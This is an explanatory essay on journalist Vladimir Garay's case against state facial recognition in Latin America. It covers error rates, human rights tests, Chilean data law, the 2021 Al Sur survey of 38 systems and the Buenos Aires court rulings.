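# Vladimir Garay on AI, surveillance and digital rights in Latin America

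## Who Vladimir Garay is and what the debate is about

Vladimir Garay is a journalist who worked for Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that began in Chile in 2005 and is active across Latin America. His main writings on artificial intelligence deal with facial recognition, software that compares a captured face with stored faces to establish or confirm who someone is. Jamila Venturini and Garay surveyed state use of this software in 2021, and their *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina* dates most of the systems they found to 2018 or later. Governments had bought them mainly for cameras in streets and stations, and sometimes to check who collects a benefit or uses a public service.

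Officials promise safer cities and more efficient services. Garay and allied organisations reply that the software makes mistakes and scans everyone to find a few people, and that governments have usually installed it without a proper legal basis or any public discussion. The dispute continues. In January 2026, the Argentine news article *Reconocimiento facial* (2026) described new or larger systems in Santa Fe, Salta, Mendoza and Quilmes, similar to one that the courts had banned in the city of Buenos Aires.

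### Garay's career

The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, met in Berlin in November 2019. A Derechos Digitales colleague introduced "Vladimir" as "our advocacy Director", and he then chaired a session on surveillance technology with speakers from several Latin American countries. His surname does not appear in the transcript, Internet Governance Forum's *Technology And Surveillance In Latin America* (2019), but the employer, job title and subject all fit Garay.

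By 2023 Garay's job had changed to director of communications, according to the staff list in Derechos Digitales' *Reporte Anual 2023*. Garay does not appear on the staff lists in the organisation's *Memoria anual 2024* and *Memoria anual 2025* (Wahnish, 2026), or on its August 2026 team page, *20 years defending digital rights in Latin America*. The organisation's recent statements on AI are therefore evidence of its views, not Garay's.

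CELE's *Informe de actividades* lists a Vladimir Garay as senior coordinator in 2025 at the Center for Studies on Freedom of Expression (CELE), a research centre at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires. This is probably the same person, since CELE has worked alongside Derechos Digitales for years, but neither organisation says so. Garay's work at CELE is on other subjects. The blog Observatorio Legislativo CELE carries two posts from 2025 under Garay's name, one on disinformation policy and one on a United Nations review of internet governance.

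Garay also signed the *CELE submission to the Co-Facilitators of the 20-year review* (2025), in which he asks the negotiators to drop the phrase "ethical dimensions" from a heading on human rights. His reason, which also matters for surveillance, is that human rights have a firm basis in international law, whereas nobody can enforce an ethical principle in court and each reader may interpret it differently.

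### Derechos Digitales and Al Sur

Claudio Ruiz founded Derechos Digitales and remains on its board, according to OpenGlobalRights' profile *Claudio Ruiz*. Its staff come from more than ten countries and include lawyers, engineers, social scientists and journalists. They do research, lobby legislators, go to court and run public campaigns. In 2025, Wahnish recounts, they presented arguments to Ecuador's Constitutional Court against a new intelligence law and spoke in Chile's Chamber of Deputies on regulating deepfakes. They generally hold that technology can serve people but does not do so by itself. Venturini, Lara and colleagues (2025) call it a field of dispute and not a destiny in *Latin America in a Glimpse*.

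The organisation has a settled position against facial recognition. It runs a website that collects news, legal documents and campaign material on the subject, and Derechos Digitales' *Facial recognition* sums up the site's message as "facial recognition doesn't protect us, it harms us". The heading of the 2021 survey's conclusion uses nearly the same words. Given this position, readers should consider the survey's counts, which others can check, separately from its verdicts.

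The survey was published by Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups and academic centres that had eleven members in 2023. Derechos Digitales and CELE are founding members, and Derechos Digitales says it manages funds and coordinates joint research. Member organisations gathered the survey data in their own countries, and Venturini and Garay wrote the text. Al Sur states on the project's website that the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, paid for the work.

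### Garay's main texts

Some of these texts are Garay's own, some are joint work, and in others Garay was the editor and other people made the arguments. In order of date they are:

- 2018: a column on facial recognition and the law, by Garay alone.
- November 2019: a regional report on facial recognition, Garay (2019), by Garay alone. It opens with Guillermo Ibarrola, who spent six days in custody in Buenos Aires for a crime he had not committed.
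- January 2020: the 2019 edition of *Latin America in a Glimpse*, the organisation's yearly review, Derechos Digitales (2020). Garay edited it, and the chapters have their own authors; Juliana Guerra, for example, wrote the one on feminism and technology.
- 2020: a report on algorithms, with Garay as editor.
- 2021: a second column on facial recognition, by Garay alone.
- 2021: the Al Sur survey of 38 state systems in nine countries, by Venturini and Garay.

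The survey has stayed in use the longest. Derechos Digitales was still citing it in November 2025, in its *Submission on AI and FoAA*, a paper on AI and the freedom to assemble and protest.

### How facial recognition works

The basic technique dates from the 1960s. It spread much later, after cameras improved, storage became cheap and engineers learned to train software on very large collections of images. Venturini and Garay explain that every system needs at least a way to capture images, software to analyse them, and a database of faces for comparison.

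In rough outline, a camera takes a picture, and the software finds the face in it and turns its features into a template, a set of numbers that describes that face. The software then compares this template with those in the database and scores each pair for similarity. The system reports a match if a score passes a threshold that the operator chose beforehand, so a match means that two images are similar enough by the operator's standard.

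A fault in any of the three parts can spoil the result. Poor light, a small image or a turned head may hide the points that the software needs. The software may have been trained on too few faces of a certain kind, which makes it worse at telling those faces apart. According to Venturini and Garay, such errors most affect women, people with dark skin and trans people. The database may hold an old photograph or one under the wrong name, so that even software that works perfectly can point to the wrong person. There may also be no database. A contractor in Bogotá installed cameras for the city's bus network that could recognise faces only with a database nobody had, according to García Veiga (2021) in *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, a summary of the survey for Mexico's national university.

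A false positive occurs when the system reports a match between two different people. Joana Varon, of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights, gave a well-known example at the 2019 session in Berlin. The American Civil Liberties Union had run photographs of members of the US Congress through Amazon's software, which matched 28 of them with people the police had arrested. Amazon objected that the testers had used a threshold too low for police work. The objection has some force, but it also shows how much the results depend on a setting that the person in front of the camera never sees. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, but it also makes the system miss more of the people the police are looking for.

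### Identification and authentication

People use the words "facial recognition" for two rather different tasks. ARTICLE 19's *Diez consideraciones para el uso y despliegue de tecnologías de reconocimiento facial* (2021), a guide from an organisation that defends free expression, separates them by the number of templates involved. Identification compares one person's template with many in a database in order to find out who the person is. Authentication compares two templates to see whether they belong to the same person. (The guide adds categorisation, in which software guesses a person's sex, age or ethnic origin. That is profiling, and it need not establish who anybody is.)

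The fugitive search system in Buenos Aires used facial recognition for identification. Cameras filmed passers-by, and software compared each face with those of wanted people. A Chilean phone app used it for authentication, checking the user's face before issuing the password for the state's online services. The authorities withdrew the app after breakdowns and complaints about its security.

The difference affects the number of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Someone who tries to pass as another person in an authentication check is compared only with that person, so the chance of a false match is one in a million. A street camera that checks 10,000 passers-by a day against a list of 1,000 fugitives makes ten million comparisons. It should produce about ten false positives a day, even if none of the passers-by is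 on the list.

The harm also differs. After a false positive on the street, the police may stop or arrest the wrong person. In authentication, the more common worry is that the software fails to recognise the right person, who then cannot get a pension or a document. This is why García Veiga reports the survey's warning that face checks can become a barrier to economic and social rights, even when no police are involved.

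Both tasks use biometric data, which are measurements of the body, such as the face or fingerprints, that can identify a person. Many laws count these as sensitive data, a category of personal data with stricter legal protection. *Biometria bajo la lupa* (2025), Universidad Externado de Colombia's account of a seminar on the online marketplace Mercado Libre, also puts the face checks that companies use for authentication in this category. One reason for the stricter protection is that a person can change a stolen password but not a face. Another reason is specific to facial recognition. Venturini and Garay concede that it is less accurate than fingerprints or iris scans, but it needs no contact, so a government can use it on a whole crowd without people knowing.

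### The three tests in human rights law

Human rights law allows governments to limit some rights, including privacy, if the limit passes three tests: legality, necessity and proportionality. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind most Latin American states, applied these tests to private life in *Tristán Donoso v. Panama* (2009), a case about a lawyer's recorded telephone call. The same tests would apply to a city that wants to put a facial recognition camera on a busy street to catch fugitives.

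Legality requires a law that authorises the camera and is clear enough for people to know who may scan them, for what purpose, and how long anyone may keep the data. A mayor's press release or a purchase contract is not enough. Some authorities have relied on older laws about ordinary video cameras, but Venturini and Garay doubt that those laws suffice. They seem right, because an ordinary camera records a scene, while facial recognition takes a biometric measurement of each person in it. A legislature that approved ordinary cameras did not necessarily consider facial recognition.

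The test of necessity first requires a legitimate aim, and catching fugitives is one. The city would then have to show that the camera helps catch them and that no less intrusive method would work about as well. A count of arrests is not quite enough to show this, since the police might have found some of the same people by visiting their last known addresses.

Judging proportionality means weighing the benefit of the scan against the harm to everyone affected, including the great majority of passers-by, whom nobody is looking for. Anyone who objects to the scan has to take another street, and the camera also collects children's faces. The harm grows if officials later find new uses for the equipment. At the end of 2023, as Derechos Digitales noted, the new Argentine government announced that it would use face surveillance to identify and punish people who took part in protests. A city can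 reduce the harm by limiting its list to serious crimes, deleting the other faces at once and having an officer check every match before anyone is stopped. People who want to regulate these cameras and people who want to ban them disagree mainly about whether such safeguards could ever be sufficient.

Nobody can apply the tests without facts, which are often hard to get. The colleague who opened the Berlin session listed transparency and due process among her standards, along with legality and proportionality. A speaker from Paraguay then told the Internet Governance Forum that her organisation had asked the state how facial recognition cameras there worked, whether the police had rules for using them, and whether anyone had studied their effect on human rights. The state released the purchase records and withheld the rest, citing national security. A judge agreed that no law classified the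 information as secret, but ruled that it should stay secret because it came from the national police. The appeal court upheld the ruling without further reasoning. The organisation then brought a constitutional challenge, which still had no file number two months later.

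## The case against facial recognition in public places

Garay argues this case most fully in a 2021 column for Derechos Digitales, which Hive Mind republished in English. In the Spanish title, Garay asks which is worse, a facial recognition system that does not work or one that does. Garay argues that the systems fail, that one that worked would be worse, and that Chilean law permits neither, and concludes that there should be no facial recognition in public space.

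### The Santiago cameras

The column begins with an investigation by María Fernanda Leiva and Tamara Silva, published by the site América Transparente in September 2021. Two districts in the east of Santiago, Las Condes and Lo Barnechea, had spent US$582,880 on software from the French company Idemia, of which Las Condes paid US$517,880. Each district connected ten cameras. By December 2020, a year after the launch, the system had recognised ten possible suspects, at a cost of about US$58,000 each. The mayor of Lo Barnechea replied that nobody could judge the cameras fairly while everyone was wearing a mask.

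The count of ten is weak evidence of accuracy because it leaves out how many of the ten were actually people the police wanted and how many wanted people went unnoticed. Garay uses the case mainly as an example of how governments in the region buy this technology. An association of municipalities had awarded the contract directly, and Garay complains that such projects usually lack a proper evaluation and a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a system may affect people's rights that is done before the system is used.

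Both districts had bought surveillance equipment before, with no better results. In *Orwellian nightmares and drone policing in Chilean municipalities*, the legal scholar Pablo Contreras (2021) reports that both districts, replying to a freedom of information request, said images from their surveillance balloons had led to no criminal complaints in 2016. Garay suspects that such purchases work as political marketing. The column names Joaquín Lavín, a former mayor of Las Condes who ran unsuccessfully for president, as Chile's best example.

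Yet Garay does not think the wasted money is the most serious problem. In the column, he asks whether anyone would be discussing the cameras if they had recognised 10,000 people instead of ten.

### How often the systems are wrong

Garay's best-known example of facial recognition failing is the arrest of Guillermo Ibarrola, which opens the 2019 report. Two police officers stopped Ibarrola at Retiro, the main bus terminal in Buenos Aires, because the city's system had identified him as the man responsible for a 2016 robbery in Bahía Blanca, where he had never been. He said there must be a mistake, but in Garay's telling this made no difference because the system had already identified him. The authorities corrected the error six days later, while they were moving him to a provincial prison.

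The man wanted for the robbery had the same name as Ibarrola, and someone had entered Ibarrola's details in the record by mistake. The software seems to have matched Ibarrola's face correctly to a wrong record, so this was not strictly a false positive and differs slightly from the error Garay describes. More accurate software would have led to the same arrest. The list was wrong, and officers and officials did not check it for six days.

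Garay also cites false positive rates from two police tests of facial recognition. Chilean police found a rate of 90% when they tested the software of Mall Plaza, a chain of shopping centres, and trials by London's Metropolitan Police between 2016 and 2018 found 96%. "False positive rate" here could mean either the proportion of scanned faces that the system wrongly matches or the proportion of its alerts that are wrong.

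In a December 2018 letter to Chile's Council for Transparency, quoted by Contreras, the police said that 90% of the recognitions made by the system at Mall Plaza were false positives. The other 10% were employees of the shopping centre whose faces were already in the database. By this account, the system had not found a single wanted person. The 90% is a share of the system's alerts, but the quoted passage does not give their total number, so the percentage could come from ten alerts or from 1,000.

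Garay does not explain the London figure, but it must also be the share of alerts that were false, because a system that wrongly matched 96 of every 100 passers-by would sound an alarm for almost everybody. INCLO (2024), an international network of civil liberties organisations, gives an error rate of 81% for the same police force, a figure made public in 2019. Neither figure means that the software misjudged most of the faces it scanned.

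Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el gran hermano porteño* (2023) reports a much lower figure from Buenos Aires, where the organisations that sued the city pointed out that 141 of 1,648 people detained, about 9%, were not wanted by anyone. This figure measures something different again, because the police may have dismissed other alerts without detaining anyone, and some of the 141 may have been victims of bad records, as Ibarrola was.

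Most facial recognition alerts can be false even when the software rarely makes a mistake. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and the police are looking for 10 of them. The system recognises 9 of the 10, but also wrongly matches 0.1% of the other 99,990, which is about 100 people. (One false match per million comparisons, with a list of 1,000 fugitives, gives this rate.) The police receive about 109 alerts, and about 92% of them are wrong.

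Now suppose that the software wrongly matches only 0.001% of the others. That is one person, so only one of the 10 alerts is wrong. The share of false alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If none of the 10 had walked past that day, every alert would have been false, however good the software. A trial in a shopping centre that few fugitives visit will therefore tend to produce a high percentage of false alerts.

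Current systems can do much better than those Garay wrote about. For the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from more than three million scanned faces. That is a false alert for about 0.0003% of faces, or one for roughly every 30 correct alerts in the example above. These are the force's own figures from its operations, and they do not include the number of wanted people the cameras missed. A Chilean municipality with badly placed cameras and a poorly kept list could do far worse. Even so, 90% and 96% are no longer fair figures for the normal performance of facial recognition.

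Errors may still fall more heavily on some groups than others. Garay cites Gender Shades, a project by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, which found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex was least accurate for darker-skinned women and most accurate for white men. Because the project did not test how well software matches faces, it is only indirect evidence about street cameras. INCLO says police systems are more likely to misidentify women and people who are not white. An average error rate can hide such a difference, so a city would have to publish results by group for anyone to see it.

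When Garay wrote, good evidence therefore supported the premise that systems fail, but technical progress can weaken this premise more easily than the others. Garay seems to have expected this, since the column gives more weight to the harm a working system would do.

### A system that works

Garay thinks perfect accuracy is impossible, but wrote in 2019 that even a perfect system would create a dystopia in which every movement could be observed, recorded and examined. In the 2021 column, Garay develops this into an objection about the presumption of innocence, the control of public space and people's control over their own faces.

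The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt. Garay argues that mass facial recognition contradicts this principle, presumably because it checks everybody as a possible suspect. Taken literally, this claim goes too far, because the principle mainly governs criminal proceedings, and airports search every passenger without accusing them of a crime. His argument is stronger if he means that the police normally need a reason to investigate a particular person, and that these cameras remove that requirement. Ibarrola's arrest comes closer to the literal claim, because he had to convince the police that he was not the robber.

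People in a street can see each other, but they are mostly anonymous, and nobody keeps a list of who was there. A network of cameras with facial recognition could make such lists, which together would show who visited a clinic, a union office or a demonstration. Some people might then stay away. Derechos Digitales wrote its 2025 paper on protests for a United Nations inquiry that covered these "chilling effects", which are hard to measure because people who stay at home leave no record of their reasons.

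Garay's remark about faces is the most original part of the argument, though also the shortest. In the column, he warns of the "technical management of our identity" and the loss of autonomy over our faces, and Al Sur uses almost the same words on its survey's website. A comparison with identity cards helps explain the point. A police officer has to ask to see a card, so the holder knows about the request. Where cameras recognise faces, going outdoors amounts to showing the card to every camera. Unlike a phone, a face can't be left at home, so people have no practical way to refuse.

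A defender of the technology could grant most of this and propose a much narrower system, in which a judge authorises the police to look for one murder suspect in one bus station for three days. The software would compare each passer-by with a single template and immediately delete the faces that do not match, so nobody could use it to reconstruct where other people have been. False alerts would also be rare. At one false match per million comparisons, scanning 100,000 passers-by would produce an average of 0.1 false alerts, compared with about 100 for a list of 1,000 people. The list in Buenos Aires had about 47,000 names, including people wanted for minor offences, according to a critic quoted in La Nación's *¿Es inconstitucional el reconocimiento facial porteño?*.

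Several legal writers favour regulation over a poorly designed ban. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, a professor of constitutional law in Valencia, argues in the subtitle of *Sistemas de inteligencia artificial con reconocimiento facial y datos biométricos* that it is better to regulate well than to ban badly. His article deals with biometric identification in general, whereas the Argentine study *Los sistemas de reconocimiento facial* applies the proportionality test directly to surveillance and grants that it has a very relevant role in preventing crime. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, reports growing agreement abroad that police should use the technology in public only for serious crimes or threats to life, with permission from a judge or another outside authority, and never routinely or for petty offences.

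Garay could answer that the camera in the bus station still has to measure everyone's face to find one person. That is true, but the harm to each person is small if everyone else's templates exist for a fraction of a second and nobody can retrieve them. The claim that a working system is worse than a broken one looks weak for a search this narrow. It is much stronger against the systems governments have actually built, which have permanent cameras, long lists and no judge.

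The more serious difficulty is that the police might not keep to the narrow search. Chatham House cites Brazil's 1996 wiretapping law as a warning. The law won praise for meeting international standards, yet judges granted permits so easily that there were 21,925 authorised phone taps during the protests against the 2014 World Cup. Supporters of a ban also point out that military governments in Argentina, Brazil and elsewhere imprisoned and killed their opponents within living memory. Even if a careful government used the tool only to search for murder suspects, the next government would still have it.

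### What Chilean law allows

Garay's legal argument came before his others. In late 2018, Mall Plaza started using facial recognition in one of its shopping centres, in collaboration with the municipality of Las Condes. On 16 November, Garay published a column calling the system illegal in its title. The 2019 report gives the reasons, and the 2021 column applies them to the districts' street cameras.

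The argument is that mass facial recognition is illegal in Chile, whether or not it works. Article 10 of the country's data protection law forbids anyone to process sensitive data, including biometric data, unless a law authorises it, the person consents, or the data are needed to grant health benefits. No law authorises mass facial recognition, and people do not consent to it by walking down a street or into a shop.

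The most disputable step in the argument is classifying biometric data as sensitive. Garay says there is no doubt that it is, but acknowledges that most data laws in the region do not mention biometric data by name. Chile's definition of sensitive data covers people's physical characteristics, which fits facial measurements well. Contreras also concludes that biometric data is sensitive, and finds neither a legal basis nor consent for collecting it.

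The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in 1986 that a restriction of rights needs a law passed by the legislature. A Chilean municipality could cite its general legal power to adopt local public security measures to justify scanning everyone's face, but that power and an internal protocol are unlikely to satisfy the test of legality.

Chilean judges have been less strict than this reasoning suggests. Contreras criticises the Supreme Court for accepting municipal surveillance with camera balloons and drones, subject to conditions, although no specific law authorised it. Those cases did not involve facial recognition, so they do not refute Garay, but they make it uncertain whether a Chilean court would have agreed that the illegality was clear. The conditions were also poorly enforced. When the Council for Transparency inspected the drone programme in Las Condes, it found the door of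 the operations room permanently open.

A new data protection law, Law 21.719, was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) reports that in November Congress approved a bill to postpone it to 15 October 2027, partly because the agency that is to enforce it does not exist yet. By 19 November the Chamber of Deputies had approved the postponement and the bill was ready to become law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the bill changed the date but not the law's substantive duties. With the postponement in force, article 10 of the old law continues to apply.

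The new law is more likely to strengthen Garay's argument than to weaken it. It gives biometric data special treatment, as a letter in Diario Financiero (2026) confirms, which should settle most doubt about whether a face template deserves stricter protection. A municipality would still need to show a legal basis for its cameras. The bigger change is in enforcement, where Contreras blames much of the illegal surveillance on the lack of an independent authority. The new agency is meant to be that authority. The government expects it to issue criteria for applying the law before October 2027, and their treatment of cameras in public places may matter more in practice than the wording of the statute.

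### A debate in Congress or a ban

The ending of the 2021 column seems inconsistent. Garay demands a legislative debate on whether society accepts facial recognition in public space, and adds that even if the answer is yes, a debate would let legislators set limits, controls and requirements. But a few lines later, the column closes with "No to facial recognition in public space!"

Garay wants legislators to vote on facial recognition, so that a mayor with money to spend cannot settle the matter alone, and he wants them to vote for a ban. These demands are consistent, and a ban would normally come from an elected body anyway. The column points out that a number of cities have chosen one. By 2019, the US cities of San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville had adopted bans.

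But the two demands are harder to reconcile if Garay means the claims about rights literally. If scanning a crowd always violates the presumption of innocence, a majority in Congress cannot make it acceptable, and there is no point in discussing limits and controls. If limits and controls could make it acceptable, the technology is not always incompatible with rights, and the refusal depends on a judgement about how Chilean authorities would use it. Garay never chooses between these positions in the column. The second is easier to defend because what the authorities have done can be used as evidence, while anyone defending the first has to explain what is wrong with the three-day search for a murderer.

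Other organisations have faced the same problem. INCLO's *Ojo con la vigilancia* (2026) is about curbing police use of facial recognition, but it also includes rules for that use. Police would have to give an independent body an impact assessment before starting a system, and that body would publish a report every year. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022), by data protection authorities from many countries, also sets conditions, including a clear legal basis, necessity and proportionality. An organisation can prefer a ban and still want these rules where it can't get one. But the rules could make some degree of mass surveillance seem normal, a concern Chatham House attributes to the association European Digital Rights.

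Chatham House suggests a moratorium, in which governments switch the systems off until safeguards exist. It finds the arguments for a ban compelling but considers some safeguards better than none. A moratorium would suit Garay's argument well, because it would stop systems that have no legal basis and leave Congress free to decide. The authorities would also have to show that their safeguards work before switching the systems back on.

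A ban would be easier to enforce than detailed rules in some ways, as its supporters often assume, but it would still require inspections because facial recognition is software that an operator can add to ordinary cameras. In 2019 the Chilean government announced a plan for 1,000 street cameras, 130 of which would be linked to police monitoring centres and capable of facial recognition in the future. A passer-by could not tell whether anyone had turned it on, so inspectors would need access to the control room.

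## What the 2021 survey of 38 state systems found

In his 2021 column, Garay complains that two Santiago districts bought cameras without a legal basis or a proper evaluation. The survey he and Venturini wrote for Al Sur that year helps show how common this was in the rest of the region.

### How the organisations collected the data

In April and May 2021, member organisations completed a standard form for each system they found in their own country. The form covered the system's purpose, status, suppliers and type of contract. It also covered safeguards: a legal basis, public participation, a prior impact study and an external audit. To fill it in, the organisations sent information requests to public bodies, interviewed officials and companies, searched the press and government websites, and consulted journalists and activists.

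Venturini and Garay included only systems that were part of a public policy, and left out those in shops, shopping centres and private banks. The distinction was not always clear, as they counted cameras that a private operator ran in the São Paulo metro and a system that suppliers donated to the company organising a festival in Campina Grande, Brazil.

Chile had ten of the 38 systems, Brazil six, Colombia five and Argentina four. Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Paraguay had three each, and Peru had one.

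### Status and legal basis

Of the 38 systems, 22 were active, three were in a pilot phase and eight were still being installed. The other five count as shut down, although two, Bogotá's bus cameras and a Chilean plan against fare evasion, had never operated. Brazilian courts had stopped two more, and the fifth was the Chilean phone app for state passwords. Thirty systems served public security and 31 monitored public spaces, and these groups largely overlap.

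Only 14 systems had any claimed legal basis, and the authorities usually cited a rule about something else, such as the duty to prevent fare evasion. Venturini and Garay give three examples of rules that do mention biometric identification, but one was a Colombian bill that the Constitutional Court was still reviewing. The local experts they consulted thought none of the 14 adequately protected human rights.

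### Consultation, impact studies and audits

Venturini and Garay found that public consultation was generally lacking, but they count the exceptions inconsistently. In the body of the Spanish text they name one, a Chilean surveillance system that elected regional councillors had discussed. In the conclusion they count two. The second is probably the fugitive search system in Buenos Aires. Organisations were able to send letters about it to the city's legislature, but its human rights committee never held the discussion it had planned.

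The survey's body also identifies only one prior impact study, in Buenos Aires, while its conclusion counts two without identifying the other. The Buenos Aires study is doubtful. The city told the Association for Civil Rights (ADC), an Argentine organisation, that it had run tests to reduce errors and had restricted the data and the staff with access, but these measures are not a human rights impact assessment. *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022), the Chatham House study, reports that the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy criticised the city in 2019 and 2021 for skipping the necessary privacy assessment. At least 36 of the 38 systems had no prior impact study, and possibly none had an adequate one.

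For external audits the figure is three in both places, though the body gives the total as 40 systems, apparently by mistake. None of the three was an independent test of a working system:

- Bogotá's mayor had announced possible audits of the city's data agency.
- A university had supervised the installation and operation of the biometric equipment on Bogotá's bus network, where facial recognition never worked.
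- A Buenos Aires law provided for a committee of legislators to monitor the cameras.

### Secrecy and direct awards

Paraguay cited national security to justify secrecy, but it did not keep the supplier of its cameras secret. A local company, Tecnología, Seguridad y Vigilancia del Paraguay, had won a US$3 million tender for cameras in Asunción and five other cities. The constitutional challenge by the Paraguayan organisation TEDIC was still pending when Venturini and Garay wrote.

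Paraguay has since installed more cameras. TEDIC's *Not with my face* describes them in streets, football stadiums and public offices, and says they still lack transparency and oversight. The sports ministry signed a US$1,733,000 agreement for the stadium cameras in October 2023, according to TEDIC's *Con mi Cara No*, before a 2024 law allowed them at stadium entrances. Paraguay has had a data protection law since November 2025, but TEDIC does not expect it to be put into practice until late 2027.

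In Chile, public bodies answered information requests so slowly that the researchers could identify suppliers for only one of the ten systems, in the Santiago district of San Joaquín. With more time, they could probably have identified some of the others, since journalists named Idemia as the supplier in Las Condes and Lo Barnechea a few months later.

A direct award, in which the government picks a company without competing bids, makes it harder to judge the price or the choice of company. The government of Aguascalientes, in Mexico, directly awarded a contract worth about US$36 million for a command centre with 40 facial recognition cameras. It argued that no equivalent service existed, or that an open procedure could reveal confidential information. Venturini and Garay point out that other governments had put similar projects out to tender, so the award may have broken the state's procurement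 law.

Tenders were the most common form of contract, ahead of direct awards, according to Al Sur. Some systems involved no ordinary purchase. China paid for a US$9.3 million Huawei system in Panama, and in Lima a company installed cameras in exchange for help with laying its telecommunications network. Such deals may escape the procurement rules that would otherwise give the public some information.

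### Foreign software and local resellers

Local companies won many of the contracts but seldom wrote the software. They installed cameras, provided connections and maintenance, or resold a foreign product. The city of Buenos Aires paid the Argentine company Danaide about US$1.5 million for a system whose software reportedly came from NtechLab, in Russia. ADC confirmed the Russian origin through an information request. Caeiro reports that the developer claimed an accuracy of 80%. That figure means little unless we know whether the other 20% were missed fugitives or false positives.

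This arrangement makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. The police can blame the software, while the reseller may not know how it works and the developer is abroad. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) notes that using proprietary software without independent audits limited the state's own control over the system in Buenos Aires.

The Mexican state of Coahuila dealt directly with a foreign manufacturer, the Chinese company Dahua. The governor met the company on a visit to China, and the state presented the project soon afterwards, with Dahua's chief executive at the launch. The state gave Dahua, by direct award, a contract worth 600 million pesos (about US$29.5 million) to install and maintain a system with 300 facial recognition cameras in 11 cities. The project was in a pilot phase in 2021, and a court had recently agreed to hear a challenge to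 it.

Dahua told the press that it had "tropicalised" its algorithms to recognise the "Mexican phenotype". Venturini and Garay infer that the company may have had access to Mexicans' data to train its software. This is plausible, since training on local faces can reduce errors. But the remark does not show where the faces came from or whether anyone consented, which a proper impact study would have examined.

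The United States sanctioned Dahua in 2019 over its part in the repression of Muslim minorities in China, and in early 2021 the American press reported that its software could pick out Uyghurs, one of those minorities. Dahua's record does not show that Coahuila planned anything similar, but the state did choose a supplier with a known human rights problem, without competing bids.

### Whether the systems reduce crime

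The survey form had no questions about arrests or crime rates, so the results cannot show whether the systems made anyone safer. The results can still support the claim that governments installed these systems without safeguards.

Governments say that these systems work. After a judge suspended the Buenos Aires system in 2022, the city's deputy mayor, Emmanuel Ferrario, wrote that facial recognition had led to the arrest of more than 2,000 murderers and rapists, according to El Cronista's *El vicejefe de Gobierno porteño cruzó a Milei*. The organisations suing the city gave a total of 1,648 detentions for offences of every kind, which is hard to reconcile with his figure. The two counts may cover different periods, but Ferrario's would need a supporting list of cases to be credible.

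Even a reliable count of arrests would not show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. A better test would compare crime in stations with and without the cameras, before and after installation. The officials Caeiro quotes offered no such comparison. Argentina's transport minister said that 82% of passengers felt safe on trains and predicted that the cameras would make them feel even safer.

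Caeiro compared the Buenos Aires system with a police trial at São Paulo's 2020 Carnival. She found that officials in both cities justified the technology on public safety grounds, bought it through opaque procedures and had a weak legal basis for it. She also criticises the rules on keeping data as vague and thinks the police databases reinforce existing discrimination. Her findings agree closely with those of Venturini and Garay, but they are only partly independent because some of her evidence comes from ADC and other campaigning organisations.

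Caeiro thinks the purchases were politically motivated, since voters worry about crime and cameras are a visible response. Garay suspected the same motive in the Santiago districts. Caeiro also calls the technology disproportionate in São Paulo, partly because the state's murder rate in 2018 was 8.2 per 100,000 people, compared with 27.4 for Brazil as a whole. This argument is less convincing, since a fairly safe state may still have fugitives worth catching.

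Venturini and Garay do cite one figure about arrests, from Brazilian organisations which found that 90% of 151 people detained through facial recognition were Black. This doesn't show whether the software was at fault. If most of the people on the police lists were Black, even software that made no errors would have produced a similar result, and the bias would lie in the lists.

### The count since 2021

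Venturini and Garay say that their list is not exhaustive, and it greatly undercounts systems in Brazil. They counted six there, while a Brazilian institute cited by Caeiro had already found facial recognition in 30 cities by 2019. The federal public defender's office and the research centre CESeC counted at least 376 active projects in Brazil by April 2025, which could cover almost 83 million people, about 40% of the population, as reported in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025).

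Al Sur published an update by different authors in 2025. They rechecked the original 38 systems and added 45, for a total of 83 in 15 countries. The update covers more countries and its total includes systems that have stopped, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Argentina offers a fairer comparison, with four active systems in 2021 and six in the update, according to Clarín's article *Reconocimiento facial*. Chile still had more active systems than any other country.

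### The court cases

The best evidence of how one of these systems operated comes from the Buenos Aires case. The city introduced its system by ministerial resolution in April 2019, but the legislature did not give it a basis in law until October 2020. The Argentine Observatory of Information Rights (ODIA) and the Centre for Legal and Social Studies (CELS) sued the city in 2020. Derechos Digitales submitted a brief in the case, *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908/2020-0*.

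In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system after the detention of a woman who should not have been on the fugitives list, according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema*. In July the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case and upheld the city government's appeal against the suspension, as La Nación reported in *Reconocimiento facial*. But on 7 September another judge, ruling on the main claim in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), declared the way the city was using the system unconstitutional. An appeal court confirmed this in April 2023, and the system was still suspended in August 2026.

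The lawsuit showed that the city had retrieved biometric data from the national identity registry about ten million times, although the fugitives list had fewer than 40,000 names. Some retrievals may have concerned the same person, so the city may have looked up fewer than ten million people. A technical examination found that someone had added 15,459 people who were not on the list to the search system. Amnesty International says that no court had authorised a search for them. CELS told Canal Abierto that the law allowed the city to use the system only to look for people on the list.

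These facts support Garay's warning about what a working system makes possible. They also show that written safeguards can fail, because the city had rules restricting searches and broke them. The courts objected to how the city had used facial recognition but did not hold that it is always unconstitutional, which leaves room for a system with better controls. In *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, Costa criticises the 2023 ruling for leaving aside how the city had contracted the software and the secrecy around it.

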